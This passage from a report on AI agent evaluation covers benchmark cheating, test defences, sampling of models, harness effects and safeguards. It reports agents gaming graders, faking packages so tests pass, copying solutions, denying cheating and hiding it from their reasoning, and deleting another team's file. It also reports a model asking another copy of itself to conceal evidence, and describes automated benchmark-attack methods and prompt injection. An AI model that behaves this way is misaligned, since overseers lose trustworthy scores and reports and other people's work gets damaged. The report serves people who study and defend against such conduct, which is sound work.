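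Missed cheating is harder to correct, because nobody normally rereads the runs that the reviewer passed. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their reviewing model overlooked signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. They added a program that searched every transcript for suspicious phrases and commands. It caught some of what the model had missed, but it also flagged legitimate attacks, since a hacking puzzle can require reading a secret file on the target. The reviewing model rechecked each disagreement, and a person settled those that remained.

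AISI checked its monitor against cheating that people had already found. The check estimates how often the monitor misses known kinds of cheating, but it cannot cover methods that no human reviewer has noticed. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability results and says that, to its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected them. It acknowledges that this assurance depends on how well it detects cheating.

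### Asking the model

When AISI asked models whether they had cheated, they did not reliably admit it. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was allowed, and they may have misunderstood the rules. A denial is therefore weak evidence that a run was honest. A confession is more useful because it can direct a reviewer to a particular step in the transcript.

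Reading the model's written reasoning has similar limits. AISI found that models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write before each action, rarely wrote any before the action that broke the rules. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Kouremetis and colleagues found seven such cases under their sternest instruction, in which the model referred to the rule before breaking it.

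METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. OpenAI had avoided training the model on the content of its reasoning, which reduces the pressure to hide its intentions, and had found and shared incidents from its own use of the model. Less reassuringly, in some of those incidents the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if later models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. To check whether they had, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which they do not normally get in a test shortly before release.

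## How to keep a published test informative

Reading transcripts catches cheating only after it has happened, so people who maintain benchmarks also try to make the tests harder to game. They have seven main defences:

| Defence | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | Training on the test tasks | Training on similar tasks | Outsiders cannot check the tasks |
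| Regular new tasks | Training on the latest tasks | Practice on the same type of task | Older models need new runs |
| New templates | Fitting to a generator's existing patterns | Habits that suit everything the generator produces | People have to write and check them |
| Limited score feedback | Tuning through repeated submissions | Fitting done without the leaderboard | Developers miss small, real gains |
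| Separation of agent and grader | Tampering with the grading | Faulty tasks and unfair tests | Some legitimate methods stop working |
| Audits before release | Known kinds of flaw | Flaws that only stronger agents reveal | Expert time |
| Published run records | Hidden shortcuts and undisclosed settings | Problems that nobody looks for | Records can reveal tasks and solutions |

### Held-out tasks and new templates

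For the coding test *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), working engineers wrote 100 tasks based on unpublished code changes. The test's developers hold back 76 of the tasks and checked all 100 for overlap with 93 public benchmark datasets. These steps make it unlikely that a model has trained on the tasks themselves. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that a model developer's training tasks may still closely resemble the held-out ones.

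In the office suite, holding back 50 instances spread over all 20 templates would have the same weakness as using new seeds, because a developer could still practise every template. Holding back every instance of five templates would test unfamiliar work better, but the score would be less precise. With the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, a score of 60% would have a standard error of about 13 points instead of 8.

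*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger change to CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. The tasks are real, and the grading is automatic. When agents were scoring close to the maximum, the team assembled 19 tasks, mainly from new fields such as physics and engineering. Twelve agent setups scored 84% to 100% on these tasks, compared with 85% to 97% on a corrected version of the original test.

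High scores on the original test therefore did not depend on its particular fields, though the new tasks had the same structure as the old ones. With only 19 tasks, a score of 89.5% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 69% to 97%. Even this small set took considerable work to build. The team started with 30 tasks, removed 12, edited 8 and added 6, then removed another 5 after finding more errors.

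### The Ladder rule

A developer can learn about held-out tasks without seeing them if it can submit many entries and see each score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows this for a competition to predict hidden yes-or-no labels. An entrant submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 submissions, the combined entry would score about 61%, but it would still be right only half the time on new questions.

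Blum and Hardt propose a rule that limits what each score reveals. Before the competition, the organiser chooses a margin. Then, for each submission:

1. The organiser calculates the score on the held-out tasks without showing it to the entrant.
2. If the score beats the entrant's last released score by more than the margin, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin and releases it.
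3. Otherwise, the organiser shows the last released score again.

Suppose a developer submits five versions of an agent to a held-out set of 200 office tasks, and the margin is 5 points:

| Version | Actual score | Ordinary leaderboard shows | Ladder shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5% | 55.5% | 55% |
| 2 | 57.0% | 57.0% | 55% |
| 3 | 54.5% | 54.5% | 55% |
| 4 | 59.0% | 59.0% | 55% |
| 5 | 61.5% | 61.5% | 60% |

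On the ordinary leaderboard, the developer sees that version 2 passed three more tasks than version 1 and version 3 lost five. It can keep each change that seems to help and undo the others, even if the differences are due to luck. Under the Ladder, the developer learns only that versions 2, 3 and 4 did not score above 60%. After the first release, the displayed score can rise at most 20 times, however many versions the developer submits, because each rise is at least 5 points.

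Blum and Hardt's proof relies on this limit. With k submissions and n tasks, the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √(k/n). With a well-chosen margin, the Ladder's error is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly as submissions increase.

For a typical agent test, however, the proof guarantees almost nothing. With 200 tasks, a 5-point margin and ten submissions, the formula allows an error of more than 60 points. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10 points after 100 submissions, with 95% confidence, would take about 40,000 independent tasks. Adding seeds to the same 20 templates could not produce that many independent tasks.

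The formula describes the worst case, and the rule did much better in Blum and Hardt's experiments. They used a version that automatically sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the previous best. Under an attack like the one above, the ordinary leaderboard became badly misleading, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a photo-rating competition on the contest site Kaggle, and the rankings barely changed. Entrants had not overfitted much in that competition, so the replay shows that the rule does little harm to an honest contest but doesn't show that it improves one.

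The rule also assumes that each entrant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. This could matter for AI companies, since some tested many variants at once on Chatbot Arena. In *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), Hardt added randomness to the rule, which makes the worst-case error shrink faster as the test grows.

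The Ladder's main drawback is that it hides small improvements as well as lucky gains. In the example, version 4 might really be 3 points better than version 1, but the developer would have to use its own tasks to find out.

### Keeping the agent away from the grader

The Ladder does not stop an agent from copying the answers or altering the grading. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* how they blocked both in a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro, which has real tasks and automatic grading. In an earlier trial with internet access, a leading model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 tasks that it passed. When the team blocked GitHub, the site that hosts the code, the model still passed 237 of those tasks, so it had needed the copied solution for only about a third of them.

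In the new version, the agent can reach only the server that runs its model. When it finishes, the harness saves its code changes, applies them to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests there. The fresh copy proved necessary because some agents that could not download a software package made a fake one. With the fake package, the tests passed in the agent's workspace, but they failed in the fresh copy, which did not contain it. A fake included in the saved changes would still work in the fresh copy, so the team also checks those changes.

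Restrictions can also rule out methods that a human would reasonably use. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the agency now runs coding tests fully offline but lets agents in cybersecurity tests install packages and visit approved sites. CAISI also found that its instructions for CVE-Bench had been too strict. They barred agents from looking up further details of a vulnerability, although human researchers would normally download and study the program's source code. The new instructions allow this but still forbid looking up published attacks.

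### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

Maintainers can look for such weaknesses before any agent finds them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) presents BenchJack, an AI system that audits agent benchmarks by attacking them. It works out how a benchmark runs and grades its tasks, searches for flaws, and then builds an agent that tries to score as highly as possible without doing the tasks. The attack must follow the benchmark's normal procedure and use only the information and actions available to a real model.

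BenchJack audited ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and WebArena, and reported 219 flaws. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. All ten are graded automatically, but they mix real and synthetic tasks.

The flaws fall into eight classes. Three concern access: the agent shares an environment with the grader, can reach the answers, or has more permissions than it needs. Three concern misplaced trust: the grader runs code the agent supplied, relies on results the agent could have altered, or uses a language model that the agent's text can mislead. The other two are loose text matching and gaps in the scoring logic. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to how easily an agent could inflate its score.

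Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs stopped nearly all the original attacks, but BenchJack often found new ones. The repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. In some of the others, the agent being tested and the grader run so closely together that the maintainers would have to redesign the test.

The team continued with the four that had responded well: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. (AgentBench had started somewhat lower, at under 90%.)

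If the share of exploitable tasks falls to zero, that means only that BenchJack found no further attack. The same AI tool, Claude Code, powered both the attacks and the repairs, so both may miss the same flaws. Fixing the flaws that auditors know about also doesn't make a test valid. For example, closing the loopholes in SWE-Bench Pro does not fix the roughly 30% of its tasks that OpenAI judged broken. A repair could even make a grader reject more correct work, and the share of exploitable tasks would not show this.

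### What it took to repair SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues also tried to fix the broken tasks, which took much more human work. Two AI-assisted audits flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing them, or about two hours per task. When an engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution tried to solve the task from the new text. The team kept the change only if the second engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

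In one task, an agent had to list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test expected a name without the ending ".app", but the instructions did not mention this, and no agent had passed. After the engineers added the requirement to the instructions, all five systems they tried solved the task.

The audits missed many problems, and a final review of the whole set led to changes in another 340 tasks, including reworded instructions in 116. Altogether, the team individually repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, about two-thirds of the benchmark.

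The best system, Claude Opus 5, now passes 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested passes 87.2%. A fair test can therefore be too easy to rank the leading agents. The team selected 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but these do not separate the top four systems either. Dan and colleagues argue that the full set is still useful for comparing cheaper models, measuring cost and checking that an update has not broken an agent. But the official fixes were public before the models' training ended, so some of the high scores may be due to models having memorized them.

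Some faults would be hard to find before release, however thorough the checks. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 errors and 20 tasks with shortcuts in CORE-Bench by studying the transcripts of strong agents. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to encounter an error or use a shortcut. Maintainers therefore have to repeat their audits as agents improve.

### Private problems and who can check them

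OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro because anyone can read its public tasks. If a benchmark keeps its tasks private, outsiders have to trust its owner to find the mistakes. FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics run by Epoch AI, shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of secrecy. Models can run code while they work on its problems. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the test, and a program checks the final answers, so both the tasks and the grading are artificial.

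Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's summary of Epoch AI's posts, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors had therefore affected comparisons between models less than estimates of how much mathematics they could do.

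Publishing the problems might have exposed the errors sooner, but only if qualified people had checked them. SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were already public when OpenAI recommended the test, and the company took about five months to discover how many were broken.

A small public sample can reveal a high error rate without giving away the whole test. If 42% of the problems are faulty, a random sample of 12 will contain about five faulty ones on average. Epoch AI publishes 12 problems, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a correction to one of them. Several models had correctly answered that problem as originally worded. But a public sample is a reliable guide to the private problems only if the owner picks it at random and checks it no more carefully than the rest.

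A company being tested may also have access to the private problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns the 300 problems it commissioned. It can see the problems and all the solutions except those to 50 held-out problems. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems but needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else.

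Many of the mathematicians did not know about OpenAI's involvement when they wrote the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, who said Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about it. OpenAI agreed verbally not to train on the problems. There is no evidence here that it did, but outsiders cannot verify this, and OpenAI's rivals did not have the same access.

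The 50 held-out problems allow a partial check, because a model trained on the solutions to the other problems should do worse on these. But the check is not sensitive, since if a model scored about 50% on both sets, the gap between its scores would have a 95% margin of error of about 15 points. OpenAI also has the wording of the 50 problems and could work out the answers itself.

Even a developer with no special access may see private tasks when someone tests its model. Unless the evaluator can run the model on its own computers, each task passes through the developer's servers. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the tasks or training on them, but the evaluator has little way to check.

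Published run records let outsiders check results as well as tasks. SWE-bench publishes the transcripts of many leaderboard entries, so when people discovered that agents could find fixes in a project's version history, they could check which entries had done so. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that those evaluators were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own agents had been online. For private tests, CAISI suggests releasing records for a representative subset of tasks and describing how the evaluators ran the test and reviewed the transcripts.

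Ganhotra proposes a stricter rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Publishers would have to report the results of their audits, any hidden requirements in the tests, their checks for leaks, and a separate score on the cleanest tasks. The rule would also cover companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding test without describing the tasks or how it had checked them. OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro audit also fell short of this standard, because the company did not say which tasks it had judged broken, so others could not exclude those tasks and recalculate their scores.

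### New tasks and old scores

Organisers who regularly introduce new tasks can publish each set after using it, which combines openness with some protection. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that continually collects real tasks from GitHub, like those in SWE-bench. The team runs every model five times in the same harness and marks a result as possibly contaminated if any of the tasks are older than the model's release.

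Collecting tasks automatically provides a steady supply of new tasks but lowers their quality. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model to predict whether people would judge a task's tests to be correct. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. When predicting whether people would judge the problem description to be clear, the model was right 79% of the time, no better than always giving the more common answer. The team acknowledges that some tasks may be impossible to solve from their descriptions.

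New tasks also make scores from different dates hard to compare. Badertdinov and colleagues tested the same models on tasks from January 2025 and from March and April. Although neither model had changed, GPT-4.1 fell from 31.1% to 26.7%, while Llama-3.3-70B rose from 8.2% to 11.2%. If a new model had earned Llama's second score, it would have looked like a 3-point improvement. Adjusting every score by the same number of points would not make the two periods comparable, because the two models moved in opposite directions. With only 294 tasks in the benchmark, chance may explain much of both changes.

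The simplest solution is to run the older models again on the new tasks, which costs money and is possible only while those models are still available. SWE-rebench's leaderboard lets readers choose a range of dates and shows scores only for models that the team has tested on the whole range. In February 2026, the team also removed worked examples from the prompt and dropped a limit of 80 steps, because newer models no longer needed either. That was reasonable, but older scores therefore came from a different harness as well as different tasks. FrontierMath's corrections had a similar effect, and Epoch AI at first recalculated scores for only some models.

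Small updates also make scores less certain. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, the team has moved from small monthly updates to larger ones, such as a 110-task batch covering March, April and part of May 2026. Even with 110 tasks, a score near 50% can have a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. Larger batches give more precise scores but take longer to collect, so more of their tasks are old by the time anyone uses them.

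Once published, the tasks also become practice material. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's public collection had grown to 860 tasks by June 2026. The same project offers more than 21,000 tasks for training agents.

Some researchers avoid fixed tasks. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) has AI models compete in a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*, in which they persuade, form alliances and vote each other out. A model cannot memorise the answers because its opponents adapt, and a better model can always overtake the leader. However, the results show only how models compare with one another, not what any of them can do. They may also depend on which other models are playing, because in 999 games, models were 8.3 percentage points more likely than other companies' models to vote for a finalist from their own developer.

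## How far a few tested models represent deployed systems

Even a well-maintained test covers only the models that someone ran on it, in the setup they chose. People generalize the results in two ways, sometimes both at once. They apply results from the tested models to other models, as when a newspaper reports a study of six models as a finding about "AI agents". They also apply results from a tested model to a deployed system, which is the model as people use it, with a particular version, harness, set of tools, safeguards and users.

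Evidence about how models differ may not help predict how a deployed product performs, and vice versa. Running 50 models in the same simple harness would show a lot about how the models differ but little about any product. A month's trial of one company's assistant would show a lot about that assistant but little about differences between models.

### What a handful of models can show

Suppose the office company wants to know whether its suite predicts how supervisors rate the same agents at work. It tests five models and finds a correlation of 0.8 between scores and ratings. To calculate a margin of error, statisticians convert the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

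z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.8, z is 1.10, and with five models the standard error is 0.71. Converted back to correlations, the 95% interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.99. The suite might predict the ratings almost perfectly, or higher scores might go with slightly worse ratings. With 20 models and the same correlation, the interval would run from 0.55 to 0.92, and the company could be confident that higher scores go with better ratings. Extra tasks and runs would measure each model more precisely, but the sample would still be only five models.

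The formula also assumes that the models are independent. Models from one developer usually share training data and methods, so they tend to have the same strengths and faults. If N models come in families of m, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, then:

effective number of models = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If scores within a family have a correlation of 0.8, twelve models in three families of four carry about as much information as 3.5 independent models. Testing a fifth model from each family would raise this to just under 3.6, while adding a fourth family of four would raise it to 4.7. A researcher with a limited budget therefore learns more from testing a new developer's models than from testing more versions of familiar ones. The gain from a new developer may be smaller than these figures suggest, because developers train on much of the same web text.

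Small samples are weakest as evidence that something never happens. If a share q of all systems would fail a safety test, ten randomly drawn systems would all pass with probability (1 − q)¹⁰. This probability is still 5% when q is 0.26, so even if all ten pass, up to 26% of all systems might fail. If the ten came from three families whose members always behaved alike, they would provide only three independent results, and the limit would rise to 63%.

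Researchers choose models that are famous, new, or affordable to run rather than sampling at random, and no complete list of systems exists to sample from. Even a random sample of models would not reflect how much each one is used, because a model with a billion users would count the same as one with a thousand. The 26% assumes an ideal sample, so the error in a real study could be larger.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

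The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, shows how much the choice of models can matter. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 synthetic scenarios, which Gray Swan's researchers wrote and keep private. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that each variant runs five times.

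Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
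| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

One Google model cheated in 8.0% of runs and another in 62.8%. A study that tested only one of them could have reported either figure as the rate for Google's agents. Because models from the same developer can differ this much, a researcher cannot assume that one represents the others.

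The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and none cheated in more than 10% of runs. If a researcher had tested only those seven, the formula for random samples would have put the upper limit on the share of models that exceed 10% at 35%. In the whole tracker, at least nine of the 20 models, or 45%, exceed it. The formula fails here because the seven are not a random sample.

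The rates are also less precise than they appear. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be due to chance. Both models differ from Gemini 3.8 Flash by more than chance can plausibly explain. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

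### A trend that depended on one model

The choice of models affects estimates of progress even more than estimates of performance at a given time, because a trend depends heavily on the earliest and latest models. METR's study of project maintainers compared how quickly five models improved on real tasks when judged by an automatic grader and by the maintainers' decisions. Scores from the automatic grader rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster, with a standard error of 5.5. On that estimate, the benchmark increasingly overstated how useful the agents' first drafts were.

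METR then kept only the models that had led the field when they came out, which removed GPT-5. The difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The 95% interval ran from about −20 to 28 points, so the data could not show whether the gap was growing or shrinking. GPT-5 came out late in the period and wrote lower-quality code than the Anthropic models, which probably lowered the maintainers' trend. The four remaining models were all Anthropic's, so the estimate covered only one developer.

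The original standard error gave little indication of this because it included the uncertainty in each model's pass rate but not how much the result could change if other models had been tested instead of these five.

The trend also varied between software projects. In Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation, the automatic grader's scores rose 21.4 points a year faster than the maintainers'. In the machine-learning library scikit-learn, they rose 12.1 points a year more slowly. The average gap between the two kinds of score varied much less, at 23.3 points in Sphinx and 18.3 in scikit-learn. Removing GPT-5 reduced the overall gap only from 24.2 to 20.6 points. METR therefore considers the gap well established and the evidence for the trend weak.

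### Predicting untested models from an index

Testing a few models may well be enough, because models that do well on one test of ability tend to do well on others. A researcher who knows a new model's general ability may therefore be able to predict its score on a test it has never taken.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined measure from Epoch AI, is built on this regularity. It gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. It then chooses the values that best fit all the published results:

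predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Because many models have been tested on some of the same benchmarks, the index can be used to compare two models that never took the same test, and to place a new test on the same scale. Suppose a model with an index of 150 passes 40% of the office tasks, and one with an index of 160 passes 70%. Those two results fix the curve relating index to pass rate, which predicts that an untested model with an index of 155 would pass about 56%. Testing a third and fourth model would show whether the curve fits.

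The idea has a precedent in the "observational scaling laws" of 2024. Older scaling laws required training a series of increasingly large models, which few researchers outside large companies can afford. The observational method instead takes existing models' benchmark results, reduces them to a few general dimensions of ability, and uses those to predict results on harder tests, including agent tests. Developers use such indices too. OpenAI has its own version of the Epoch index, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the company's safety report for those models.

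If the office suite fits the curve well, the effective number of models matters less, because the researcher no longer treats the tested models as a random sample. The models only have to cover the range of ability, so five spread evenly between 130 and 170 would be more useful than twelve between 160 and 165.

The predictions are good for separating weak models from strong ones but poorer for choosing among the best. The curve predicts the average result for models of a given ability, but a buyer needs the result for a particular model. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the index, yet they were 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own staff tasks. A model trained on similar office tasks would also score higher than the curve predicts, and a buyer couldn't tell this from its index score.

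### Why behaviour is harder to predict than ability

The argument for an index depends on tests agreeing with one another, but tests of behaviour agree much less. Desai and colleagues showed this for single-question safety benchmarks, and results from agents suggest the same.

In Gray Swan's tracker, models rank differently depending on the behaviour tested. Google's newest Gemini models cheat more than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models, but Faisal reports that they were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A single "safety index" fitted to both tests would hide this difference from buyers.

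General ability does not seem to predict cheating well either. AISI found no clear trend in its tests, but it treats its cheating rates as lower bounds, and comparisons between models could be wrong if one model's cheating is harder to spot than another's.

One plausible reason is that developers can change a model's behaviour without much affecting its ability. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. A company can change what it rewards in training, or add examples of honest failure, and the next version may behave differently while scoring about the same on mathematics. Unwanted behaviour can disappear or come back from one version to the next, while ability tends to rise.

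Results from a few well-spaced models, together with an index, may be a reasonable basis for predicting other models' abilities, but a claim about a model's behaviour requires testing that model.

### The same model in two harnesses

Even when a benchmark tests the same model that is deployed, we still have to infer how the system around that model will perform. Researchers have studied the harness more directly than any other part of that system. The clearest experiment uses ARC-AGI-3, the set of invented games, where both the tasks and the grading are artificial.

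ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's stored reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts:

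| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

The headline scores for this model, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from runs that differed in both effort setting and harness. When the effort setting was the same, changing the harness shifted the score by 36 points at maximum effort, 45 at high and 60 at medium.

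The effect of effort also depends on the harness. Raising effort from medium to maximum added 24 points in the Standard harness and almost nothing in the Provider Adapter. A tester who used only the Provider Adapter would have concluded that effort hardly affects the score. In the Standard harness, medium effort cost nearly twice as much as maximum effort, because the model needed more actions to finish each game.

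Part of the gap may come from how the test is scored. A model that has lost its earlier reasoning may have to explore the same game again. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, so the extra actions lower the model's score even if it eventually wins.

The pattern continued with newer models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these results:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
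| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Gemini 4 Argon scores 16 points above Claude Fable 5.2 when each model's best figure is compared, but 31 points below it when both run in the same harness. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Argon in both comparisons, by 20.5 points in the same harness and by 2.5 points on best figures. The second lead is smaller at least partly because neither model can score above 100%.

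The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the case. Three models scored between 49.8% and 81.2% in the Standard harness, and only the model can explain that spread. Which combination of model and harness is relevant depends on the use. The Standard harness suits comparisons between developers because it treats them alike. The column for the other harness is more relevant to products that preserve the model's reasoning between requests. Someone whose software keeps only short notes should not expect 100%.

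### How often the harness matters this much

ARC-AGI-3 is probably an extreme case, because an agent has to discover the rules of each game and remember them for many turns. When METR ran models in Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding harnesses, it found no significant difference from its own harnesses. This is useful evidence that a competent general harness can be good enough for coding tasks, but it is limited because METR's confidence intervals are wide. With an interval such as 5 to 40 hours for a single model, a harness could increase the time horizon by 50% without producing a statistically significant difference.

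Other differences come from published scores rather than experiments, so they are harder to interpret. Marie notes that Anthropic reported a score of 75.4% for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while Meta reported 68.3%. Besides the instructions and tools, a harness controls when to shorten a long conversation, how long to wait for a slow program and whether to retry after a crash. Any of these, or a difference in the test's version, might account for the 7-point gap.

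In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, among other sources, and concluded that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system. For instance, the agent may never have received a file it needed, or may have lost track of its work after a restart. Jarmak also found that improving one part of the system often doesn't improve the final result. If an agent is failing because it lacks a permission, a better search tool will raise its scores on search tests without improving its finished work. The review is structured but not exhaustive, and the strength of its evidence varies by topic.

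### Versions that change under the same name

A deployed model can change while its name stays the same. Developers let customers request a model by an alias, such as "gpt-4o", and can later switch that alias to a newer version. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, point out that developers do this silently, so two papers that name the same model six months apart may have tested different versions. Readers cannot work out which versions were tested without the dates of the runs.

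How much this matters depends on how much the versions differ. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% about two months later. Customers could see that change because the versions have different names. If the same update had happened behind an alias, a buyer's September test would have understated the ability of the system running in November. A hidden change in the cheating rate, like the one between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, would matter more, because a company might have built its checks around the older rate.

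Published scores can also change. Constantin reports that five metrics for GPT-6 Astra changed after its launch, so a buyer who copied them on launch day may still be using the old figures.

A buyer can protect itself fairly cheaply by regularly running a small test of its own. Suppose the office company runs its 200 tasks every month and the pass rate falls from 60% to 50%. Because the tasks are the same both times, the company can count how many results changed, as in the earlier example of cluttered mailboxes, and decide whether the fall is more than chance. If it is, the test will show that the earlier score no longer describes the system, though not what the developer changed.

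### Permissions and safeguards

Evaluators usually let an agent act without asking for approval, because a person can't practically approve every step in a test with hundreds of runs. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which the agent ran in Claude Code with the permission checks turned off, inside a sealed-off environment that limited which files it could reach. An employee using the same program normally may have to approve commands before they run. The test doesn't measure whether that employee would stop a harmful action, approve it without reading it, or slow the agent down so much that the work is no longer worth delegating.

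Evaluators sometimes turn off a model's safeguards, which makes the tested system differ from the deployed one. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose designers did not plant a way in. AISI turned off the models' safeguards against hacking and warns that its results therefore do not reflect how the models perform in public use.

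That choice is right for a government that wants to know the worst a model could do if someone stole it or got around its safeguards. It would mislead a company that wants to use the model to test its own network, because the public version may refuse. The reverse mistake, which is more dangerous, is to test a model with its safeguards on and take its refusals as evidence that it lacks the ability. The refusals show only that the safeguards worked in those runs.

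A safeguard can also redirect a request instead of refusing it, for example by passing it to a weaker model. Suppose the office assistant passes 60% of tasks, but a filter sends one request in ten to a model that passes 30%. The overall rate falls only to 57%, which a company might never notice. If the redirected requests are the security team's, however, that team's pass rate is halved. To describe the deployed system, a tester has to leave the filter on and record which model answered each request.

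The chance that a single attack succeeds is a poor guide to the risk from a determined user, who can keep trying. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attack gets Gemini 4 Neon to help with chemical weapons at 5.7%. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance, someone who tried 20 times would succeed at least once about 69% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and Faisal reports that the safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

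### Users and other agents

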